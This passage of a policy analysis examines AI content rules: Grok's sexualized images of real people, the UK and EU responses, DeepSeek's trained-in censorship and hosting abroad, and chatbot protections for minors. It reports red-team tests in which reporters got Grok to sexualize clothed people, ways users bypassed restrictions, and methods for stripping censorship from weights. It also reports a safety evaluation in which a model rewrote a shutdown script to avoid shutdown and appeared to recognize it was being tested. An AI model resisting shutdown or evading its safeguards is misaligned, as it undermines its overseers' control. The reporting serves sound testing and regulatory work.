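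A geoblock also depends on the location of the user requesting the image, even though the person harmed is the one depicted. A user in a country without such a law could generate a picture of a woman in London, and the UK geoblock would not prevent it. If the user then posted it on X, people in London might see it too. The system can also misjudge the user's location, for instance when a traveller's phone still connects through a network in their home country.

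Geoblocking lets a company obey a strict law in one country without imposing it on everyone else, which matters when the law requires political censorship. It is harder to defend blocking only in some countries when the pictures sexualize people who haven't agreed to them, because few people would call such pictures a matter of local taste. However, a broad rule also blocks pictures made with consent. X's geoblock covered all real people, so a user in the UK would be unable to make a picture of themselves in a swimsuit.

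Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok altogether in the same week. This removed its harmless uses along with the harmful ones, but it didn't depend on X to decide which functions to switch off.

### What testers found

The Associated Press checked the new rules on the morning of January 15, hours after X announced them. Kurtenbach reported that free users could still edit images with X's editing button and on the standalone website and app. The tool also made pictures of people in bikinis for a free account in California. The Washington Times (2026) got the same result with X's editing button that afternoon.

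These checks show that the subscriber limit didn't cover the standalone app or even every route on X. They are weaker evidence about the geoblock, since X might not have counted California among the places where such pictures were illegal. Both checks also took place within a day of the announcement, so X may not have finished making the changes.

Grok's public account became more cautious. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reported that one of its measures of Grok's images on X had fallen below 10% by January 13–14, and took this as a sign of new safeguards. Most of that fall must have come before the announcement late on January 14. Later that month, the New York Times found that Grok mostly ignored requests on X to put women in bikinis, although it still produced some other revealing images. The Times noted that the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where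 users could make sexual content in private.

AI Forensics found that users could get far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts, on Grok's website and app than on X. As of January 19, the group was still finding images from Grok Imagine of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the images to French regulators.

AI Forensics (2026) also analysed 2,000 conversations between users and Grok that month. It found that the "overwhelming majority" of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and that the conversations also included deepfakes of political figures. This is good evidence that people could still make such material after the restrictions, but a collection of things users made doesn't show how often Grok refused, so it can't give a success rate. The people pictured may also not be real, so the finding can't show how often users got around a rule about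 real people.

On January 20, by contrast, Grok refused Euronews's request for a sexual image and replied that xAI had blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing. This was a single request, and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is weak evidence because it can be wrong.

The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a more systematic test by nine reporters at the news agency Reuters. The six men and three women, who worked in the US and the UK, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to make the people in the photographs look sexually provocative or humiliated, and often told it that those people hadn't consented. They didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts.

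| Round | Requests | Sexualized images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Grok's training therefore didn't reliably make up for the missing filter, even when the request explained the harm.

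Grok still complied with two-thirds of requests in the second round, nearly two weeks after the announcement, so it is unlikely that the earlier failures were only a delay in switching on the new rules. The Independent noted that Reuters couldn't determine why the rate was lower in that round. It may have been chance, since a difference this large would arise at least one time in ten if each round were a random sample of similar requests.

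Across both rounds, 24 requests failed, but Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases, it gave an error message, sent nothing, or produced a picture of somebody else. Some of these failures may have been faults rather than safeguards.

At least one of the successful requests came from a reporter in London, where X had said its geoblock applied. Reuters distinguished the Grok chatbot from the public Grok account, but it didn't break down the results by country or say whether each reporter used the chatbot inside X or the standalone one. The geoblock failed if the London reporter used Grok inside X, but it wasn't meant to cover the standalone chatbot.

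Reuters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined. This is legally relevant because it suggests that a company could reasonably have been expected to block these requests in January 2026.

xAI didn't dispute any of these findings in detail. It answered questions from the Associated Press, Euronews and Reuters with the phrase "legacy media lies", which Euronews identified as an automated reply. X and xAI also didn't tell Reuters what, if anything, they had changed between the two rounds. Musk took a different approach on January 14, when he asked X users whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation.

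The problem continued after the January tests. Months later, the magazine WIRED examined public creations on Grok and found explicit images of famous women that users had made with Grok Imagine, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links that WIRED had found, but a safeguard at the point of generation would have prevented the images.

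None of these testers compared Grok's own apps with Grok on Microsoft's cloud, which has offered Grok models since May 2025. X named only the Grok account and Grok inside X in its January measures, so Microsoft customers can't infer from them that the same rules apply. A Grok deployment with Microsoft's default guardrail would have a separate filter for sexual content. But testing whether Grok was safer on Microsoft's cloud would require sending the same requests through both services, using models with the same image functions.

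### The UK investigation

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, had opened its investigation on January 12, two days before X announced its new measures. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) examines whether the company that provides X broke the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take measures to prevent it and remove it quickly. Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept the investigation open.

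The law also treated Grok differently depending on the app. On February 3, Ofcom explained that the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. When Grok posts an illegal image on X, other users can see it, so X's duties apply. When someone makes the same image privately in the standalone app, those duties generally don't apply, unless the app lets users share the image with each other or the chatbot found it through a web search.

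If the app produces pornography, xAI may have to check users' ages, and Ofcom was considering whether to investigate that. But an age check doesn't stop an adult from making a nonconsensual image. Ofcom said it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, which is the same gap that X's own announcement had left.

Other laws do apply to the standalone app. Since February 6, it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, whichever app a person uses. The UK's data protection regulator is also investigating how X and xAI developed and deployed Grok, whether they used personal data lawfully, and whether they had appropriate safeguards against harmful images.

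Ofcom also planned to collect its own evidence. On February 17, it gave notice that it would test X and Grok on X using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*, 2026). The test didn't include the standalone Grok app.

Ofcom narrowed its investigation on October 14. It had discovered that some accounts gave access to age-restricted pornography on X without proof that the user was an adult. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children without making any findings. The investigation now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

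As of that update, Ofcom hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe it did, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

### The Commission's case and the missing risk assessments

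The European Commission opened its own investigation into X on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Platforms must do this in advance and report on it every year, so the Commission can examine whether X prepared properly as well as how it responded.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that X did not assess Grok's risks as it should have. X has published three annual risk reports, and none of them mentioned or assessed Grok. Vergnolle looked at the legal and technical links between X and Grok, which comes in three variants, and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

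This argument is most convincing for the Grok account, because it posts on X, where users see the results. It is less obvious that X has to assess an app that people can use without visiting X, although images from the app can easily end up there. Vergnolle wants the Commission to clearly define what counts as a related system, so that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their reports.

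Naming Grok in a report would not have been enough by itself. One of X's reports called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk of its spread as low, on the grounds that X had controls in place. Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A risk assessment that considered the team's size might have reached a different conclusion.

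As of December 3, Vergnolle treated the Commission's case as still open and saw it as a test of whether the EU enforces its existing laws. If the Commission can't act on child sexual abuse material, which is plainly illegal, it will struggle with vaguer risks such as disinformation. Vergnolle therefore questioned whether the EU needed another law.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Both have applied since December 2, 2026. They were not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added them in March 2026, after the events on X.

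One prohibition covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material, with narrow exceptions under national law. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) gives medical and scientific purposes as examples of what those exceptions can protect.

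An image model that can draw people can usually be made to draw them naked, so a ban on every system with that ability would cover many ordinary products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) avoids this by making the ban depend on the system's purpose and safeguards. A company may not put a system on the EU market if

*I* or (*F* and not *S*),

where

- *I* means that producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose,
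- *F* means that this result is reasonably foreseeable and people can reproduce it without significant technical changes to the system,
- *S* means that the system has "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An app that advertises undressing people is illegal under *I*, whatever filters it has. For a general system such as Grok, *S* can decide the case. If two companies offered models with the same abilities, only the one without adequate safeguards would break the law. A missing filter, which before the ban was evidence that a company had been careless, can now be one of the elements that make the product itself illegal.

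The word "adequate" matters as much as "reasonable". An explanatory part of the regulation says that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It lists possible measures, including refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, limits on use, and ways for people to report misuse. A company has to consider foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards. A filter that works only when users don't try to evade it probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a geoblock that many users could easily avoid.

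The ban is narrower than X's January rules in one important way.

| Realistic image of an identifiable adult, made without consent | Does the ban on intimate material cover it? |
|---|---|
| The person's genitals or exposed breasts are visible | Yes |
| The person is in sexually explicit activity | Yes |
| The person is in a bikini, with no intimate parts exposed | No |
| Someone brightens an existing nude photograph without exposing more | No |

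Most of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry would therefore fall outside the ban. An extremely skimpy bikini might fall within it, because the regulation counts exposed buttocks as intimate parts. Reuters' 74 successes in 98 requests would be strong evidence that Grok could repeatedly produce unwanted sexualized images, but the reporters hadn't asked for the kind of image that the EU later banned. The images of full nudity and sexual acts that AI Forensics found are closer to what the ban covers, if they showed identifiable people who hadn't consented.

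All of those tests also took place before December 2, so a regulator would need evidence of how Grok works now, and it would make sense to test every route. The app would need adequate safeguards whether the regulator treated it as a separate system or as part of a single Grok system. Even in a single system, strict rules on X wouldn't make up for an unprotected app, because people could still produce the banned result there.

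Whether the ban applies to people who use an AI system depends on their purpose. Someone who uses a badly protected image tool to design furniture isn't violating the ban, even if the company that supplied the tool is.

### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office is solely responsible for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, and for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It would probably oversee both Grok inside X and the standalone app. That avoids some of the difficulty in the UK, where one regulator could examine Grok on X but not the same conduct in the app.

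For AI embedded in a very large platform, the regulation makes the platform's risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the AI Office's starting point. If Vergnolle is right that X left Grok out of its risk reports, the office would start with documents that don't assess Grok. It can still investigate and penalize violations of the AI Act directly.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the prohibitions apply are open for comment until January 8, 2027, so companies don't yet have its final view of what counts as adequate.

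National enforcement is uneven. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). This probably matters less for Grok than for small nudification services, which the AI Office may not supervise.

Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, the day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Commission has begun with the companies that lead people to such services, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudification apps from spreading. Operators of sites built for nudification can't cite safeguards as a defense, but the authorities still have to find those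 operators.

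## DeepSeek: filtering required in China and the same model hosted abroad

X chose where to restrict Grok's images, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has less choice at home because Chinese law limits what a public chatbot may produce. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and many other companies host them. Hosts that serve only customers outside China don't have to apply China's filters. Some of the limits disappear when a foreign host runs the model, but others remain because DeepSeek trained them into the weights.

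### What Chinese law requires

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity.

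The provider is legally responsible for the content as its producer. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it to the authorities. Penalties include warnings and suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution.

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people also has to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators. An earlier draft of the rules would have required the assessment for every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

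The Measures don't apply to companies or researchers that use a model without offering it to the mainland public, so they don't cover a host in Frankfurt with only European customers. If a foreign service reaches people in mainland China and breaks the rules, the internet regulator can ask other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably include blocking it.

### The national standard

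China set the pass rates in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, rather than in the Measures. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography |
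| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers |

An appendix describes the materials a provider needs for filtering and testing:

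- **A keyword library** of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates every week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.
- **A general question bank** of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks.
- **A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse**, covering the first two groups.
- **A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer**, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

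The provider updates the question banks every month. Because of the last of these banks, a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss China. The safest model under this standard gives an acceptable answer to most political questions and refuses only the extreme ones.

The Measures are binding, but the State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard as a recommended one. The standard's main text still uses mandatory wording. At least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and answer all others. The keyword counts, question banks and exact refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference".

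According to its introduction, the standard supports the filing and registration of services, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting approval. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, cautions that China may find the stricter parts hard to enforce because its AI companies compete fiercely.

The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A filter that deletes bad answers afterwards can't raise the 90% rate, so the developer has to train the limits into the model. The standard also requires Chinese services to filter what users type, but only the trained limits are in the weights that people abroad download.

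### A chatbot that fails by refusing too much

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to launch a chatbot and tests it with the smallest samples that the appendix allows.

| Test | Result | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 general questions | 930 answers free of all 31 risks (93%) | At least 90% | Pass |
| 300 questions it should refuse | 288 refused (96%) | At least 95% | Pass |
| 300 questions it should answer | 21 refused (7%) | At most 5% | Fail |

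The chatbot fails, because the appendix requires it to meet every threshold. The company has to reduce the 21 wrongful refusals to 15 or fewer while still refusing at least 285 of the other 300 questions.

The 90% rate is a weak test of political limits. Suppose the general bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 each on subversion, separatism and harm to national security or image. A model that failed all 150 of these and nothing else would still score 92.5%. It would fail the refusal test, however. With the minimum of 20 questions on each of the three subjects, it would answer 60 of the 500 questions it should refuse, for a refusal rate of 88%. The refusal threshold thus constrains political answers most, but the standard gives it only for reference.

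### The app, the API and the weights

| Access route | Refusals trained into the model | DeepSeek's filters | Who can add others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official app | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's API | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek and the application's builder |
| Original weights on a foreign host | Yes | No | Host and customer |
| Altered weights on a foreign host | Some removed | No | Host and customer |

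In DeepSeek's official app, filters on the company's servers monitor both prompts and answers, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes for R1. The filters can interrupt or overwrite an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status.

The API also has a filter, which can block ordinary business questions. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models on the same 2,967 questions about excerpts from companies' annual reports. For R1, V3.1 and V3.2, DeepSeek's API rejected the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company, and returned the error "Content Exists Risk". The questions concerned matters such as revenue growth, but the company's report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping.

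That is 15 rejections in 8,901 attempts, or about 0.17%. Tarn's investment department would rarely see the error if it used this API, but it might see the error every time it looked at certain companies. Spörer works at a Swiss university, so the filter probably doesn't apply only to customers in China. Under DeepSeek's API terms, functions "may also vary in different jurisdictions", so Tarn would have to test the API from each of its four regions.

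Spörer didn't send the Moutai questions to DeepSeek's weights on another host, but the study did compare two routes to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions, including six about the Japanese game company Nintendo that had no apparent political content. When Spörer sent the same 20 through an intermediary that used Moonshot's servers, the model answered all of them. A customer who tested only the intermediary would have concluded that Kimi had no such filter.

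DeepSeek acknowledges the difference between its hosted service and its released weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, a report on the risk policy that DeepSeek published on December 3, explains that the guardrails on the company's servers don't come with the weights. DeepSeek now assesses the hosted service and the release of weights separately.

### Political limits that stay in the weights

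The best evidence that political limits remain when the host changes comes from *R1dacted*, by Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025). They collected questions on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese internet. GPT-4o wrote some of the questions, but most came from Reddit and Twitter. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left about 10,030 English prompts.

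The discarding step separates political limits from ordinary safety refusals. An existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics had mixed the two. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of those prompts because many asked for something harmful as well as political.

Naseh and colleagues kept only the 10,030 prompts that R1 censored, so their collection can't show how often it censors political questions in general. R1 explicitly refused only 2.7% of these prompts. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard answer favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. The researchers found this behaviour even when people ran R1 privately, without DeepSeek's servers.

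Later studies also found that counting refusals misses most of the effect. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive prompts, 32 from each of four models, and judged that 78% of R1's answers used propaganda framing and 34% contained factual errors. These rates are rough because they are based on only 32 answers. In the same study, DeepSeek's V3-0324 seemed to single out topics sensitive to the Communist Party when tested with eight prompts, with a difference of 75 percentage points, but the difference vanished with 32 prompts.

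*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models deflected in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A European host that tested only in English and counted only refusals could easily conclude that its model was unrestricted.

*Detection Is Cheap* also suggests a way to tell political censorship from a safety refusal. The Chinese models refused to discuss Tiananmen even when the question was neutral and factual. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the requests became more extreme, as one would expect if the aim is to prevent harm.

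*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political requests with negligible malicious intent. Switching to an American model might therefore change which political subjects a user can discuss without removing every limit.

### Ordinary safety refusals

A foreign host that runs the model without DeepSeek's political filters also runs it without the company's safety filters. The most recent test is *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, published in November. DeepSeek commissioned it, but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek couldn't veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with and without additional guardrails.

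Without guardrails, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Both figures may be unreliable because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested in this kind of test.

The results on deliberate misuse matter more to a host. When attackers adapted their prompts to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the risk, and helped most against biological risks. With guardrails, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

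Concordia AI ran all its tests through an API, using the unguarded version as a proxy for downloaded weights. A foreign host's version might be safer if the host added its own filters, or less safe if it also changed the model. The model was less capable than the leading open and closed models in all five areas of dangerous ability, which limits the harm it could do for now. If Tarn ran V4 Pro on its own servers, it would need to add a guardrail, for instance at its gateway.

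### Versions that others have altered

Because anyone can change open weights, some developers have tried to remove the political limits from R1. *Six misconceptions* describes two methods they have used. One is to train the model on factual answers to questions it used to avoid. The other is to find the parameters most associated with censorship and edit or remove them. Developers report that the altered models keep most of their other abilities.

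*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that R1's censorship persists across languages and carries over to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output and may have different names. A host that offers only a distilled version should still test for censorship.

Most claims about altered models come from the companies that release them, which have an interest in making the original models look bad. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and released a version with the censorship removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication as of November 1.

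Removing political refusals may also weaken safety refusals, because retraining a model or editing its parameters could remove more than the developer intended. Before using an altered model, Tarn should test it with dangerous requests as well as political ones, and compare the results with those from the original weights.

### Why the strictest rule shouldn't apply everywhere

Inside one company, letting the strictest guardrail win works well, as it does with Bedrock's additive combination. It is tempting to extend this to the whole world. If *r<sub>jk</sub>* is how strictly country *k* limits subject *j*, a developer could give every user the setting

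*s<sub>j</sub>* = max(*r<sub>j1</sub>*, *r<sub>j2</sub>*, …, *r<sub>jn</sub>*).

This would spare the developer from working out where each user is, and nobody could avoid a safeguard by switching hosts. But on political subjects, it would let each government control what people in every other country can read. A student in Taipei who asked about Taiwan's independence movement would get the answer Beijing requires.

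The restrictions would also accumulate. If 50 governments each prohibited 20 political subjects, with no overlap, the strictest-rule policy would block all 1,000 subjects for every user, including people in countries that prohibit none. Applying only local rules would block at most 20 subjects for any user.

A company can tolerate additive rules because one management is responsible for all its departments and can relax a central rule that causes trouble. States have no such authority above them, so any government could tighten the worldwide setting and no other could loosen it.

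Sometimes there isn't a strictest rule to apply. China's standard counts it as a failure if a model refuses to answer certain questions about Chinese history. If another country required models to refuse one of those questions, no single setting could satisfy both countries' rules.

Spörer's rejected questions about Moutai show that some of this export already happens without anyone adopting it as a policy. Users can choose another model, but that may not put much pressure on developers. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have built globally competitive models despite censorship.

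A supporter of the strictest rule could limit it to safety and leave politics out. That is a better policy, but someone has to separate the two. China's standard puts terrorism and harm to the national image in the same group of risks, so a developer couldn't just adopt or reject the whole group.

### A shared minimum with local additions

The alternative is a worldwide minimum *m<sub>j</sub>* for severe harms, to which each country can add. A user in country *k* would get

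*s<sub>jk</sub>* = max(*m<sub>j</sub>*, *r<sub>jk</sub>*).

China's rules would then affect users in China but not in Taipei or Zurich, and no country could go below the minimum. This would stop one country's censorship from reaching everyone else, but it doesn't justify censorship within that country, and a developer might reasonably refuse to take part in it. X made the opposite mistake with Grok when it geoblocked sexualized images of real people, treating a serious harm as a local matter.

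DeepSeek's December policy is one possible starting point for the minimum. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and has no separate category for political speech. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the conditions for releasing weights depend on how capable the model is in each of these areas.

| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
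|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of whether the model approaches a critical risk level, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the critical level, and the committee's approval |

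DeepSeek will test each model without its guardrails before releasing the weights. This is the right test for a shared minimum, because a foreign host may never add guardrails of its own. If this testing leads DeepSeek to withhold the weights of its most capable models, foreign users will be able to reach them only through DeepSeek's own services, where its political filters apply.

Safety settings added for one country should go into filters, which are separate from the weights and so aren't copied with them when the model is hosted abroad. China's standard makes this difficult because it measures the model's direct output. A developer could train one version for the Chinese public and release another abroad. The Measures seem to allow this, since they exempt models that aren't offered to the mainland public, but the developer would have to pay for training and testing both versions.

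The main objection to a shared minimum is that someone still has to choose it. One possible answer is to include only what models from different companies already refuse. Naseh and colleagues call these shared refusals "global censorship", and their examples include instructions for weapons and cyberattacks, material that sexualizes children, and methods of self-harm. But all three models they used to screen prompts were American, so agreement among them could reflect American companies' habits, including a tendency to refuse harmless political requests, as the 2025 study found in Llama.

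DeepSeek's process has a similar weakness. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from the company's own departments, and it invites outside experts only when necessary. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish its full safety analyses for the most capable models.

No choice of minimum will be neutral, but a short and specific list limits the damage from a bad choice. Developers could publish the list with a reason for each entry, and include only harms that governments with opposing political systems want to prevent. Chemical weapons would qualify easily. "Harmful manipulation" would need a much narrower definition, because a government could apply the term to its critics' campaigns.

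## Chatbots and minors: protections that depend on where the user lives

Governments agree more about protecting children than about political speech, but a 15-year-old using a chatbot still has different legal protections in Los Angeles, Sydney, London and Milan. California and Australia have rules written for chatbots, while the UK and the EU rely mostly on broader laws. The table shows the main rules in force in December 2026.

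| | California | Australia | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Services** | Companion chatbots | Chatbots that can produce age-restricted material | Chatbots that search the web, let users share content or publish pornography | All chatbots, for the duty to disclose that they are AI |
| **Content to block** | Self-harm content; for known minors, sexual images and urging them to have sex | Sexual, very violent and self-harm material | Illegal content and content harmful to children | No list specific to chatbots and minors |
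| **Age check** | Not until 2027 | Needed unless the service blocks the material for everyone | For pornography | No general duty for chatbots |
| **Crisis response** | Referral to a crisis service | Crisis and mental health information | None specific to chatbots | None specific to chatbots |
| **Penalty** | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Up to A$49.5 million | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices |

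### California's current law and its replacement

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that companies use only for customer service or productivity, so it doesn't cover Tarn's claims assistant. The bill probably covers ChatGPT, because many people use it for more than work.

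The crisis rule protects users of every age. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

Other duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must then disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The chatbot also must not directly tell the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A sexual story in text could fall outside both rules on sexual content. Because the law doesn't require age checks, a company that asks fewer questions about age may know of fewer minors and so have to protect fewer of them.

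On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law, SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, explains that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Most of its duties start on July 1, 2027. Companies will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a 15-year-old's account will start with these settings, which only a parent can change:

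- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day across all the company's companion chatbots
- no memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications

The daily limit applies to the child's combined use across access routes, so switching from the phone app to the website shouldn't reset it.

If a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the measure's text requires the company to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company shouldn't notify a parent if that could put the child in serious danger. Lecher describes the requirement more strictly, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

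The new law also deletes the current duties towards known minors. If the deletion takes effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws, those duties will end six months before their replacements begin. The crisis protocol would stay in force.

Under the current law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under the new law, children who suffer actual harm can sue, or their parents can sue for them. An earlier version mentioned punitive damages, but the final official digest, published by CalMatters (2026), does not mention them. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* describes a late amendment that narrowed families' right to sue, though it was unclear whether Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had influenced it.

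### Australia's choice between blocking and checking ages

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered codes that the industry had drafted. They cover AI-generated material and companion chatbots, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). The codes for most online services took effect on March 9, 2026. eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content* lists later deadlines for some age checks, June 27 for search engines and September 9 for app stores.

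As eSafety describes Australia's rule, a companion chatbot must either stop producing material such as explicit sexual content or check users' ages. A chatbot that refuses such requests from everyone therefore doesn't need to check ages. MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026) is too broad in summarizing the change as requiring Australians to prove their age to use generative AI. Digital Watch's *Australia introduces strict online child safety rules covering AI chatbots* adds that chatbots must prevent the kinds of conversations with minors about self-harm that the codes restrict. Besides refusing to have these conversations, chatbots must provide crisis and mental health information.

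According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a service that checks ages must use a method that is "accurate, robust, fair and reliable" and complies with privacy law. Asking only for a date of birth would probably not meet that standard. Yet CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reported in March 2026 that most of the companion services in an eSafety review relied on users to state their own ages. The review included Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI.

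The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies when a company disobeys a direction to comply. A company that breaks a code therefore seems to get an order to fix the problem before it risks the largest fine.

### Broader laws in the UK and the EU

As with Grok, the UK's Online Safety Act protects a 15-year-old only if the chatbot is, or is part of, a type of service the Act regulates, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*. ChatGPT can search the web, so the Act probably covers at least that function. A simple companion app without search or sharing could fall outside the Act, even though a lonely teenager might confide in it more than in ChatGPT.

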